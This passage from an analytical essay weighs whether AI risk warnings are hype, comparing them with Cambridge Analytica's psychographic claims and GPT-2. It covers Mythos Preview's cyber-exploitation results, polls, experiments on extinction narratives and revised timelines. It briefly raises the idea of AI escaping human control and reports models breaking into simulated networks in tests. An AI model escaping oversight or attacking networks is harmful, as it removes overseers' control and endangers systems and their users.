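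Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities "aren’t just 'hype'". Epoch did not test the model, and some of the results it used came from Anthropic or from partners given free access, but the institute's independent tests support the same conclusion. Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws was largely right, while its claim of a leap in finding them remains unproven. Wiblin made an alarmed video about the model within days of its announcement, but later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities. That was a reasonable position for someone who had not separated the two claims.

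Anthropic had also warned that such abilities would soon spread. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network was hardened against attack, but again nobody was actively defending it.

### Has credibility fallen?

The response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 suggests that people still listen to warnings about AI. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and his post had more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million. Politicians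 also responded to Coxon, including Ted Cruz, a Republican senator and former SCL/CA client, who called the risk "scary as hell".

Views do not measure belief, since people also share posts to mock them. Lichtenberg gives two other reasons for the post's reach. Americans had turned against AI data centres earlier in the year, partly over electricity bills, so they were receptive to a warning about AI companies. The post may also have started what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim, whether true or false, seems more plausible because people keep hearing it.

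Coxon had left the company, so he was no longer selling its product. Like Christopher Wylie, he is a better witness to what he saw at work than to its effects on the world. But three Anthropic safety researchers publicly supported him while still working there. One of them, Evan Hubinger, personally estimated the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. The researchers' agreement with Coxon is better evidence about how Anthropic was preparing for the danger than about the odds of extinction.

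Polls from the same autumn also show that the public is worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reported that 64% of American adults held that view and only 8% thought development was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

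These figures are evidence against a general loss of interest, but they measure concern, and Roose's claim was about trust. Someone can be frightened of AI and still think that the people warning about it are exaggerating or have something to sell. They may even be frightened because they distrust the companies. To test his claim, pollsters would have to ask people over several years how much they believe what AI researchers, company executives and campaigners say about its dangers, and no such series seems to exist.

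People can worry about AI without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that campaigns about extinction had failed to produce lasting public involvement. They thought this was because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Coxon's post does not refute their argument, because a few weeks of attention is not lasting involvement.

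### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

Kayser-Bril assumes that talk of extinction distracts people from problems that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 members of the public, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated AI's abilities, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

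The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of how capable it is of causing present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In every group, people thought present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than a catastrophe.

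However, in one result from the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so a few results would probably look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the 0.42-point difference narrowly missed significance. It did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where the estimate was 0.11 points higher.

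The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines does not distract ordinary people. They are much weaker evidence about politicians, the people Kayser-Bril was writing about, who have limited time for legislation and hear from lobbyists. The experiments also did not measure whether extinction headlines changed readers' trust in AI researchers.

### How far the comparison with psychographics goes

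| | SCL/CA | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the people making the claim sell the product? | Yes | Not at the time | Yes |
| Who could test it? | Nobody outside the firm | Anyone, after nine months | Selected partners and a government institute |
| What did outsiders find? | Ordinary methods and no proof of unusual persuasion | Convincing text and little misuse | A large advance in exploiting flaws, a less certain one in finding them |

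One similarity between the debates over psychographic targeting and AI risk is that people who profit from the technology make many of the most dramatic claims about it. This is a good reason to ask for evidence, though Anthropic's warning shows that a seller can be largely right.

Companies also keep much of the evidence to themselves. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, most readers had to take its word for what the model had done. Anthropic's secrecy was easier to justify than Nix's, because publishing details of unrepaired flaws helps attackers. But in both cases, secrecy leaves the public unable to tell whether a product is dangerous or just well marketed.

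The third similarity is that one phrase covers many claims. "AI risk" can mean biased hiring software, spam, cyberattacks, unemployment or human extinction, and each needs its own evidence, like the five claims about SCL/CA. People who cite GPT-2 as a false alarm about AI doom are using a failed warning about spam and fake news to judge a different warning. People can just as easily make the reverse mistake and treat Mythos Preview's success at hacking as proof that AI will escape human control. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, notes that developers and critics alike describe AI in magical or superhuman terms, which makes it harder to tell which claim they are making.

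The comparison between AI risk warnings and Nix's claims about psychographic targeting fails on testing, because Nix never published an experiment, whereas AI companies publish test results and outside bodies run their own tests. These tests have gaps, such as simulated networks that have no defenders, but readers can find out what the gaps are.

The comparison with SCL/CA also fails because the claims about the company concerned past elections, so investigators could look for evidence in files and voting figures. Most warnings about extinction concern AI that nobody has built, and showing that today's models are harmless or dangerous can't settle them. The exposure of SCL/CA is therefore very weak evidence about whether such warnings are true.

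### Forecasts that were too cautious

Critics who accuse forecasters of crying wolf point to predictions that were too early or never came true, but forecasters can also expect events too late. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the widely read scenario "AI 2027", revised its estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributors to the update now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Previously, even the contributor who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

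The AI Futures Project based its revision mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The take-off that Sacks dismissed would begin with such a speed-up, although he was right that several companies were still competing closely.

These are changed opinions about the future, so they don't yet show that the older forecasts were wrong. The 2027 date could also be a false alarm, and it is specific enough that critics would be able to say so within about a year. For hacking, events have already shown that the older forecasts were wrong. Anyone who had extended the trend in early 2026 would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws about seven months later than Anthropic announced it. A company that had planned its repairs around that forecast would have started too late.
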